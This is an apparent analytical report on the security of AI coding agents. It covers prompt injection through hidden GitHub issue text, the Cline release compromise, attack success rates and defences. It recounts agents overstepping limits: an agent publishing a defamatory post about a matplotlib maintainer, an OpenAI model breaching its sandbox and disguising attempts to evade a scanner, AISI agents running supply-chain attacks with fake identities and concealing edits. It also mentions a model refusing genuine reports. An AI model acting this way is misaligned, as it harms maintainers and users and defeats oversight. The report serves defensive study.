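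Most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found was harmless. In two thirds of cases, projects used hidden notes to coordinate their own agents, for example to claim an issue or record an approval. This use grew fivefold in four months, and it creates a new risk. Anyone who can comment can write a note that looks the same, and an agent that doesn't check the author might accept a forged approval.

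### The Cline release of February 2026

The best-documented case with real consequences involves Cline, another coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger this agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could have used an issue to take control of the agent and then reach the credentials used to publish Cline's releases. A separate workflow (an automated job) held those credentials, but it shared stored files with the agent's workflow.

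According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the maintainers ignored a last email from Khan on 7 February 2026. He published his findings two days later, and they removed the vulnerable workflow within about half an hour. On 17 February, someone used a still-valid key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), states that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that nothing else in the package had changed.

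The version stayed up for about eight hours before Cline withdrew it and revoked the key. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. According to the AI Incident Database, the company found no evidence that users' data had been exposed. SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the key, so the route through the issue agent is likely but unproven. Either way, the project had to replace the key, which might have been stolen, as well as remove the vulnerable workflow.

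The case also illustrates the third risk, harmful packages. An agent that sets up a project may install dozens of outside packages, many of which can run code during installation. It may choose a bad release of a trusted package, as happened here, or get a package's name wrong and install one that an attacker has published under that name. A project can reduce this risk by allowing only approved packages in fixed versions and waiting a few days before accepting a new release. Waiting even one day would have avoided the Cline release. But waiting also delays security fixes.

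### How often attacks succeed

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five current models, each in the role of the agent under attack. The tools were imitations, so no commands ran. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied, though zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% for each model on attacks of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, fully or partly carried out eight attacks (19%), seven of them against agents that sort issues. Operators have good reason to choose a cheap, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so the weakest model may be the one most exposed to attacks.

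Skilled attackers who adapt to the model do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 15 of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, and participants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. But even a low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

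An agent may be easier to mislead through a project's own files, which it normally has reason to follow. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured attacks hidden in configuration and test files.

| Agent | Success when asked to set up the project | Success when asked to run its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
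| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

The harness strongly affects how often attacks succeed. Attacks on GPT-5.4 during the test run succeeded more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

These rates come from test environments, and real workflows can be safer or more dangerous. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in live GitHub workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one serious attack worked against every provider in the configurations they tested. They had altered one of these configurations to give outside contributions access to the project's secrets. Some attacks relied on an instruction file inside the proposed change, which the reviewing agent treated as the project's own rules. When Isbarov and colleagues repeated the tests in three existing simulators, the best one missed 10 of the 14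 attacks that had worked in the live workflows, mainly because it didn't reproduce where GitHub stores credentials. It also predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's protections stopped.

### Defences and what they cost

No model can be relied on to refuse every attack, so the safest approach is to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts issues needs permission to add labels, and if it has no other permissions, a successful attack can only produce a wrong label. Cline's issue-sorting agent could run commands. However, an agent that can't run commands can't reproduce a bug, which the agents in the Berkeley trial had to do before they could fix one.

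An agent can run code more safely in isolation, on a temporary machine that holds no credentials, has little or no internet access, and is deleted afterwards. Barriers like these stopped some of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks. But many projects must download packages to build, and each exception that allows a download gives an attacker a possible way out. Shared storage can also undo the isolation, as it did at Cline.

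A project can also separate reading from writing. One agent reads the stranger's issue but can't change anything. It passes a short result, such as a label from a fixed list, to a second program that has write access and never sees the issue. This blocks instructions to steal a key, but an attacker can still influence the result. In the replay, Luna complied with four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict. The separation is also weaker if the first agent passes on free text, which can carry the attacker's instructions.

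Projects can require human approval before the agent reads an outsider's contribution, or before its work is merged or released. If a maintainer must approve each run, outsiders get no automatic service, and once the maintainer agrees, the agent is as exposed as before. Approval before a merge or release protects users better because the reviewer can inspect the result, but it takes time from people whose attention is already scarce, and an attack may try to deceive them too. One attack in Nakibly and Babo's collection asked a coding agent to build in a secret advantage for the requester and disguise it from reviewers.

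Filters seem to require fewer resources, and when Nakibly and Babo removed hidden comments before the model read the issue, none of the attacks worked. But this filter also removes the notes that projects leave for their own agents, and it wouldn't stop an attack in visible text. Searching for attacks with a language model produces many false alarms because real attacks are rare. Of 1,019 items that a model labelled as attacks, only 32 were real.

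Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer on 22 of the 43 malicious issues, and on six of them even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. A project that uses such a model to sort its issues would be safe from these attacks but would have to handle by hand some genuine reports that the model refused.

### Agents that repair vulnerabilities

The same models do very well at fixing vulnerabilities that are pointed out to them. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench, with a limit of $5 per task. Each task supplied a report of the vulnerability, an input that triggered it and commands for checking the repair. Sol had none of this on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where three quarters of its solutions failed. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that finding a vulnerability is often harder for Sol than fixing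 one.

The 97.3% probably overstates how many repairs would hold. The vulnerabilities are public, so the model may remember the developers' fixes, and a patch can stop one known attack while leaving others open. *SecProbe* (2026) reports that an expert examined 100 patches that had passed its tests and found that eight were incomplete. A repair rate of around 90% would still be very useful to a project with a backlog of known vulnerabilities, as long as someone checks the patches. These benchmarks don't count repairs that real projects accepted. Such counts would be better evidence of the benefit, especially if the projects reported them, not only the companies that sell the agents.

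An agent can also attack its own code before submitting it. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, a tool called FALCON tries to break each change and returns any successful attack to the agent, for up to five rounds of repair. On SusVibes, FALCON made the code more secure in every reported configuration and largely preserved its function. It requires extra model runs, which are easier to get than a security expert's time.

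## Cases in which coding agents exceeded their task

Coding agents sometimes do things that neither a user nor an attacker asked them to do. In 2026 an agent, apparently acting on its own, published an attack on a volunteer who had closed its pull request. Another posted a company's unpublished result on GitHub against instructions, and a third pressured a maintainer to accept malicious code. None is known to have done serious damage. Each had met an obstacle and had, or found, enough access to keep going.

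### What a single case can prove

A well-documented case proves that an agent can do something under at least one set of conditions. Similarly, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task in a test shows that a system can do it, but leaves it unclear how far the result applies to other settings.

Individual cases can't show how often agents exceed their task, because nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. If one in a million of the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September 2026 had led to an incident, there would have been 110 incidents that month, yet most teams would never have seen one. The handful of published cases could be consistent with a rate that low or one much higher, since companies can keep incidents private and may not notice them. Companies that monitor their agents closely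 will also find more incidents to report than those that don't.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so many poor contributions made with AI that they began to require a human behind every code change who could show that they understood it. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to Matplotlib. Willison (2026) notes that it addressed an issue about a possible small speedup, labeled "Good first issue" to mark it for new contributors. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request as a matter of routine.

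Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice, insecurity and guarding his territory. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post from the pull request. It later apologised in the discussion and in a new post, but left the original post online and kept opening pull requests in other projects.

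Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published with his own analysis. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This isolation protected the operator's personal data but not other people, because the agent could post on GitHub and its own blog without approval. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to reply without checking first. After the complaints about the blog post, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional".

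OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the usual tricks for getting a model to misbehave. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have written them itself.

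Nobody has established how much the operator contributed to the attack. Shambaugh gives these odds:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval;
- 20% that the operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it;
- 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted it by hand in a chat session.

Shambaugh has good evidence that software wrote the post. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, and the posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator could send the agent messages throughout, and a one-line order to attack would have left the same public traces, so the speed and length of the posts are hardly evidence that no human gave one. Shambaugh's best evidence against an order is that the agent apologised and attacked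 nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to stir up trouble. The remaining evidence is mostly the word of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their part, and there are no public logs apart from the activity on GitHub.

404 Media refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as agents on moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which is a reason to be cautious about any single story of this kind. A better way to find out whether an agent would write such a post without a human telling it to would be to run the same personality file with several models and close their pull requests many times. That test wouldn't settle this case, because the operator switched between models from several companies and hasn't said which one was running.

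Shambaugh thinks the attack did not work on him but would work today on the right person, such as someone with a secret to protect. His later post calls such harassment cheap, hard to trace and effective, though this case is weaker evidence for its effectiveness than for the other two claims. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

### OpenAI's long-running model

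The operator's role is much clearer in a case at OpenAI, where the company could read the agent's records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong in the spring and summer of 2026, when some of the company's staff were using an unreleased model that can work on one problem for very long periods.

The assignment was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The learning rate controls how much the small model being trained changes at each step. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the speedrun's own instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the speedrun's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox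 that was supposed to block outside access, then opened a public pull request.

The model made two mistakes. First, it followed a project's general instructions over a direct order from its user. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, although here the text was harmless and nobody had planted it. This mistake alone could be explained as confusion. Second, the model kept pursuing the pull request after its connection was blocked. This is harder to excuse, because the block was further evidence that it wasn't supposed to post outside the company. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they were blocked in the same way.

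OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the speedrun. The incident helped the project, but OpenAI lost control over when to publish a result, and the same access could have exposed something more sensitive.

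In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised its next attempt and wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it did this to avoid the scanner. The aim resembles the reward hacking seen on benchmarks. OpenAI was more concerned that each step could look acceptable by itself, so all of them might pass a check that covers one action at a time.

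OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, something its models had been getting worse at as sessions grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

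When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. The improvement is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions or the rates before and after. Replaying known failures also gives little evidence about new kinds, and OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

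### A command that could have stopped everything

One of the low-severity cases shows how an agent could cause an outage during routine work. In the replay, many of the model's file searches had got stuck, and every command it entered hung. It then ran `kill -9 -1`. On Linux, `kill -9` ends a program immediately, without letting it save its work, and `-1` extends this to every program the user is allowed to stop. The command timed out before it took effect.

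If it had worked, it would have ended the stuck searches and everything else running under the same account on that machine. On a machine used only for the agent's task, that might have set the work back a few minutes. Elsewhere, it could have destroyed a colleague's three-day calculation running under the same account, or caused an outage on a server that customers depend on. The severity depends on what else the account controls. The agent may not have checked this, and perhaps couldn't while its commands were hanging, but it could still have stopped and told its user.

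An engineer in a hurry might make the same mistake. Giving each job its own account and machine limits the damage in both cases. Backups make lost data recoverable, and requiring a second person to approve commands that affect a live service gives someone a chance to ask what else is running.

In two other missed cases, the model also disregarded limits. In one, when a resource it had been using disappeared, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to access some belonging to other employees. In the other, it gave a second agent broader permissions than the job required. Neither case caused any reported harm.

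### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives a count of all the runs. According to OpenAI's own account (2026), the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits.

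AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that developers normally use to block help with cyberattacks. It wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
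| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project to get into the simulated network. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it uses. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, opened a pull request and created several false identities to press one maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

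It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their coding agents, to run harmful code. A member of the public who was suspicious of one file opened it safely in an isolated environment. Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also put a server with attack code on the public internet, but the set-up didn't work.

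The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people the agents had contacted. It has since tightened internet access and added monitoring that can interrupt a run.

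A careful reviewer stopped the most dangerous attempt, which is encouraging for projects that review outside contributions closely. But AISI calls the margin narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer with a long queue of plausible pull requests might have been easier to persuade.

### Why the rate does not carry over

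Agents exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs (8%), and Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs. These rates are not estimates of how often a coding agent will misbehave while fixing a bug, because these agents were told to attack computers and were already looking for ways to break in. The filters that users of the released models would encounter were also off. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have led agents to try forbidden ones. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

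The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. A single early success could therefore raise the count in later runs. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the usual error margins for 10 in 122 would be misleading.

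It is also unclear whether the agents' output reflected any recognition that the people were real. The technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves this open, and AISI's early analysis gave mixed results. If a model treated everything as part of the exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in an ordinary project, though the maintainer faced the same malicious code either way.

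After four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, in which the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet connection.

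Anthropic's rate of four in at least 9.2 million is very low, but it can't be compared with AISI's because Anthropic looked only for severe incidents, while AISI also counted lesser ones. Anthropic's scan also relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude models and did not cover the AISI runs. Still, the two results together suggest that the conditions of a run matter far more than any general tendency to exceed a task. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, also began in a cyber evaluation rather than in work on GitHub issues. OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes and less internet access.

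### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks reached no real maintainers. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also created fake identities in external tests, and sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without an answer. Approval requests are a safeguard only if the harness stops the agent until someone answers.

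OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace settings. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Both findings can be true, because a model may keep to its limits more often in everyday coding and still break them more often when its task is to attack something, particularly if it has become much better at attacking. OpenAI's result is closer to ordinary issue work, so it is more relevant to a team that wants bugs fixed. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it acknowledges that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which limits what such results show. Average behaviour on everyday tasks can also improve while the worst cases become more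 serious.

### Comparing the causes

Each case had more than one cause. The table also includes an incident that OpenAI reported alongside the AISI runs. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, had told OpenAI's models that they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The name of a made-up target happened to match that of a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

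| Case | Unclear scope | Excess permission | Obstacle | Operator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | No rule about what the agent could publish about people | Could publish without approval | Closed pull request | Little supervision; agent left running after the attack |
| OpenAI's speedrun | Project's instructions conflicted with the user's | None intended | Blocked connection | Weakness in the sandbox |
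| OpenAI's `kill` command | Unknown | Could stop every program under its account | Hung commands | None reported |
| AISI's runs | No rules for using the internet | Open internet, filters off | Very hard task | Some faulty prompts; no live monitoring |
| Irregular's test | Real site shared the target's name | Accidental internet access | None reported | Configuration error |

Tighter permissions would have prevented or limited most of these incidents. If MJ Rathbun's posts had needed approval, the operator would at least have had to read the attack before it appeared. A working block on internet access would have kept Irregular's test from reaching the real website, and AISI's agents could have done their work with access to only a short list of download sites.

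Clearer instructions would probably have helped less. The speedrun model had a clear order about where to post and ignored it. AISI could have added a one-sentence rule against contacting outsiders, which might have stopped some of the actions, but it had assumed that models trained to behave well didn't need one. In Irregular's case, the agent did roughly what its testers had asked, but on a target they had misidentified, so a more obedient model could have done the same.

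Restricting permissions can prevent only some misconduct in open-source work, because an agent that contributes to other people's projects has to be able to write in public. The agent that insulted Shambaugh on a blog could have done so in the pull request. Projects therefore also depend on how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle.

Persistence is hard to judge because it also makes these agents useful. An engineer wants an agent to keep trying when a test fails or a package won't install. But a blocked connection or a closed pull request usually reflects someone's decision, and a deliberate block may produce the same kind of error message as a technical fault. Maintainers also often reject pull requests without explanation, so an agent that needs a reason before it accepts a refusal will often not get one.

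## What expert-level agents working at scale would mean for safety

An agent that matched an expert engineer on every change could still make software less safe overall, because it would submit far more changes than any expert and its copies could repeat one mistake in many projects. It could also make software safer by making repairs that nobody has had time for. The net effect depends largely on how much faulty work gets past review, and nobody has measured that across ordinary projects. The effect matters most inside AI companies, where agents now help build the next models.

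### Working without fatigue

A coding agent is as capable when it starts a task at four in the morning as at ten, because every new session runs the same model from the same starting state. It also needs no rest, so it can work all 168 hours in a week. A person works about 40, so one agent running continuously works as many hours as about four people, and a hundred copies work as many as about 420, if the operator can pay for them.

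None of this makes long tasks easier. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. An agent's performance can also decline during a long session, as when OpenAI's models lost track of their instructions. Starting a new session removes that problem, but the agent loses what it had learned about the code unless it left notes.

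Mistakes also accumulate even when an agent's ability doesn't decline. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents completed most of the requests individually but only about half of the 20-request chains. They completed fewer than two in five chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. An agent with a constant 95% chance of success on each request would have a similar rate, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. Once verified, the agents' code was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The damage came from mistakes that the agents didn't notice and then built on.

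Round-the-clock work gives such mistakes more time to spread. Suppose an agent with permission to merge its own work makes a bad change at six on Friday evening, then merges ten more changes an hour. By the time its operators return at nine on Monday morning, 630 later changes may depend on the bad one. The operators who have to fix this get tired, and they have no more working hours than before.

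### A simple model of harmful merges

Three quantities determine how many faulty changes reach users:

harmful merges = changes × fault rate × share of faults missed in review

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Changes | Faulty | Missed in review | Harmful merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 5% | 40% | 2 |
| Ten times the volume, same review | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 |
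| Ten times the volume, weaker review | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Fewer faults | 1,000 | 0.33% | 60% | 2 |
| Better review | 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 2 |
| Some of each | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |

The agents in this example are as careful as the people they replace, yet harmful merges rise fifteenfold. The larger volume of changes accounts for a factor of ten, and overstretched reviewers account for a further factor of 1.5. To get back to two harmful merges, either the agents would have to make one fifteenth as many faults per change as the people did, or reviewers would have to catch 96% of faults instead of 40%. Moderate progress on both would also be enough.

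Judging by the model, small differences in skill between agents and people matter less than they seem to. Within the same projects in 2025, the odds that a merged change needed a repair were about 1.6 times as high for agents as for people. A tenfold rise in volume would matter much more than closing that gap.

Automated review can lower the share of missed faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. According to a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. If it caught a third of the faults that people miss in the example, the missed share would fall from 60% to 40% and harmful merges from 30 to 20. That would help, but it is far less than better review alone would need to achieve. Anthropic doesn't report how many sound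 changes the reviewer flagged.

The result may not carry over to code that Claude wrote. Anthropic describes the bugs in its test as mistakes by its engineers, and a model may find people's mistakes more easily than its own. In *BOBA*, agents asked to review could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work.

The formula counts every fault equally, whether it is a misspelt label or a security hole that exposes passwords. A project could therefore have a larger number of harmful merges but less actual harm if its reviewers concentrated on the code that handles passwords. The formula also leaves out the faults that agents remove, and it gives only an average, which can hide a rare but very large failure.

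### When copies fail together

Suppose agents make one change in each of 1,000 projects, and each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious security hole. On average, ten projects end up with a hole. If the errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 4 and 17. At the other extreme, if all the agents share one blind spot, there is a 99% chance that no project has the hole and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, so comparing average fault rates would show no difference. But an attacker who discovered the shared hole could use it against every project.

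Real agents fall between these extremes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In the new experiment, agents wrote the program, using five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight versions passed an entry test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

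Two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 115. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

The circle through the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain all three. A version with this mistake wrongly computes that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions from several companies' models, though none of the versions written with Codex failed on any input.

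The programmers of 1986 also failed together far more often than chance would predict, and also on a few hard pieces of geometry. So shared errors aren't unique to AI, since people learn from the same textbooks and misread the same vague instructions. But the number of projects that one author's habits can affect may be new. Claude Code alone opens about two thirds of the public pull requests that Amplifying attributes to the six agents it tracks.

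Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much reliability improves when several copies of one model work on the same problem. They had 12 models solve 224 contest problems several times each and let groups of solutions vote on each answer. Groups of five drawn from all the solutions gained 44% of the reliability that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups of five from the same model. Failures coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, which is also where security holes tend to occur. Many of the models were small or old, including GPT-4.1-mini, and contest problems are much tidier than GitHub issues.

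It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, although copies of the same model still failed in much the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Models also share errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure usually given for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though it comes from other studies.

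Using several models still helps. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three of their versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, because voting removes errors that only one version makes. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share, and such mistakes probably account for most of the 419. A team that has one company's model write the code and another's review it should likewise expect fewer faults overall, but some that both models miss.

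### Repairing a shared flaw everywhere

When many copies of a model make the same mistake, one advantage is that someone only has to discover it once, whereas engineers' different mistakes have to be discovered separately. Developers can then search for the pattern in every project, have agents write the repairs and train the next model to avoid it. The tools for this partly exist, since agents are already very good at repairing vulnerabilities that someone points out to them.

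However, someone has to discover the flaw first, and reviewers that run on the same model may all miss it. Outsiders can't search private code for the flaw, and nobody can look up which model wrote a change if the developer didn't disclose it. Updating the model doesn't fix code it has already written, which other agents may imitate. Each project still has to accept the repair, and each user has to install it.

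Repairs that span several projects add another difficulty, because the changes in each repository must match. *CrossSWE* (2026) tested agents on this kind of work. For all five models, the most common cause of failure was a mismatch between repositories, such as one expecting data in a format that the other no longer sends. These mismatches accounted for 41.2% of Claude's failed attempts and 44.2% of GPT's.

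A shared flaw has an advantage over scattered ones mainly when defenders find it before attackers do and can distribute the repair quickly. If nobody maintains the affected software, the shared flaw is worse.

### From resolving issues to AI research

Much of the work of building an AI model is software engineering, so agents that resolve issues well can do part of it. If they help a company build better models sooner, those models can take over more of the work, and each round could speed up the next. AI capabilities could then improve faster than people can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic adds that the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It also thinks capable, well-aligned models might find better solutions to this problem than people have.

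Anthropic's figures support the first part of the argument, that agents can do the engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that the company merged into its production code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People may have written slightly less than the remainder, because it includes code that other programs generated. But the share of lines doesn't measure the share of the work, since an engineer may choose the problem, reject two approaches and approve a third without writing any code.

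In September, Anthropic reported a measure closer to that distinction. Under human supervision, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Agents do best when the goal is fixed and easy to measure. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison with a person is more meaningful than the 52-fold figure alone.

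Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and had several models propose a next step. A judging model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview can therefore often improve on a bad decision, which is useful to a researcher but doesn't amount to better judgment overall.

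*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so they couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra computing credit. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

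The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within ten hours. They also spent less than half their budget and exceeded the page limit. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on, much like a contributor who responds to every objection to a bad design by adding a code comment.

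Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same problems, so they are less likely to come from a fault in one model or harness. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.

### How strong the feedback is

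Even a partial speed-up could matter if it fed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the effect would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or computing power. In their model this happens when

return to research × effect of better models on research × effect of better algorithms on models > 1

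Over the period they use, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. The condition then becomes

1 × r × 6.5 > 1, or r > 0.15

where r is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. Each extra point would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

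To estimate the gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with models 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. About a year later, Anthropic's research staff estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made the staff about nine times as productive. The true gain is probably below 9% a point, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster engineering speeds up only part of the research.

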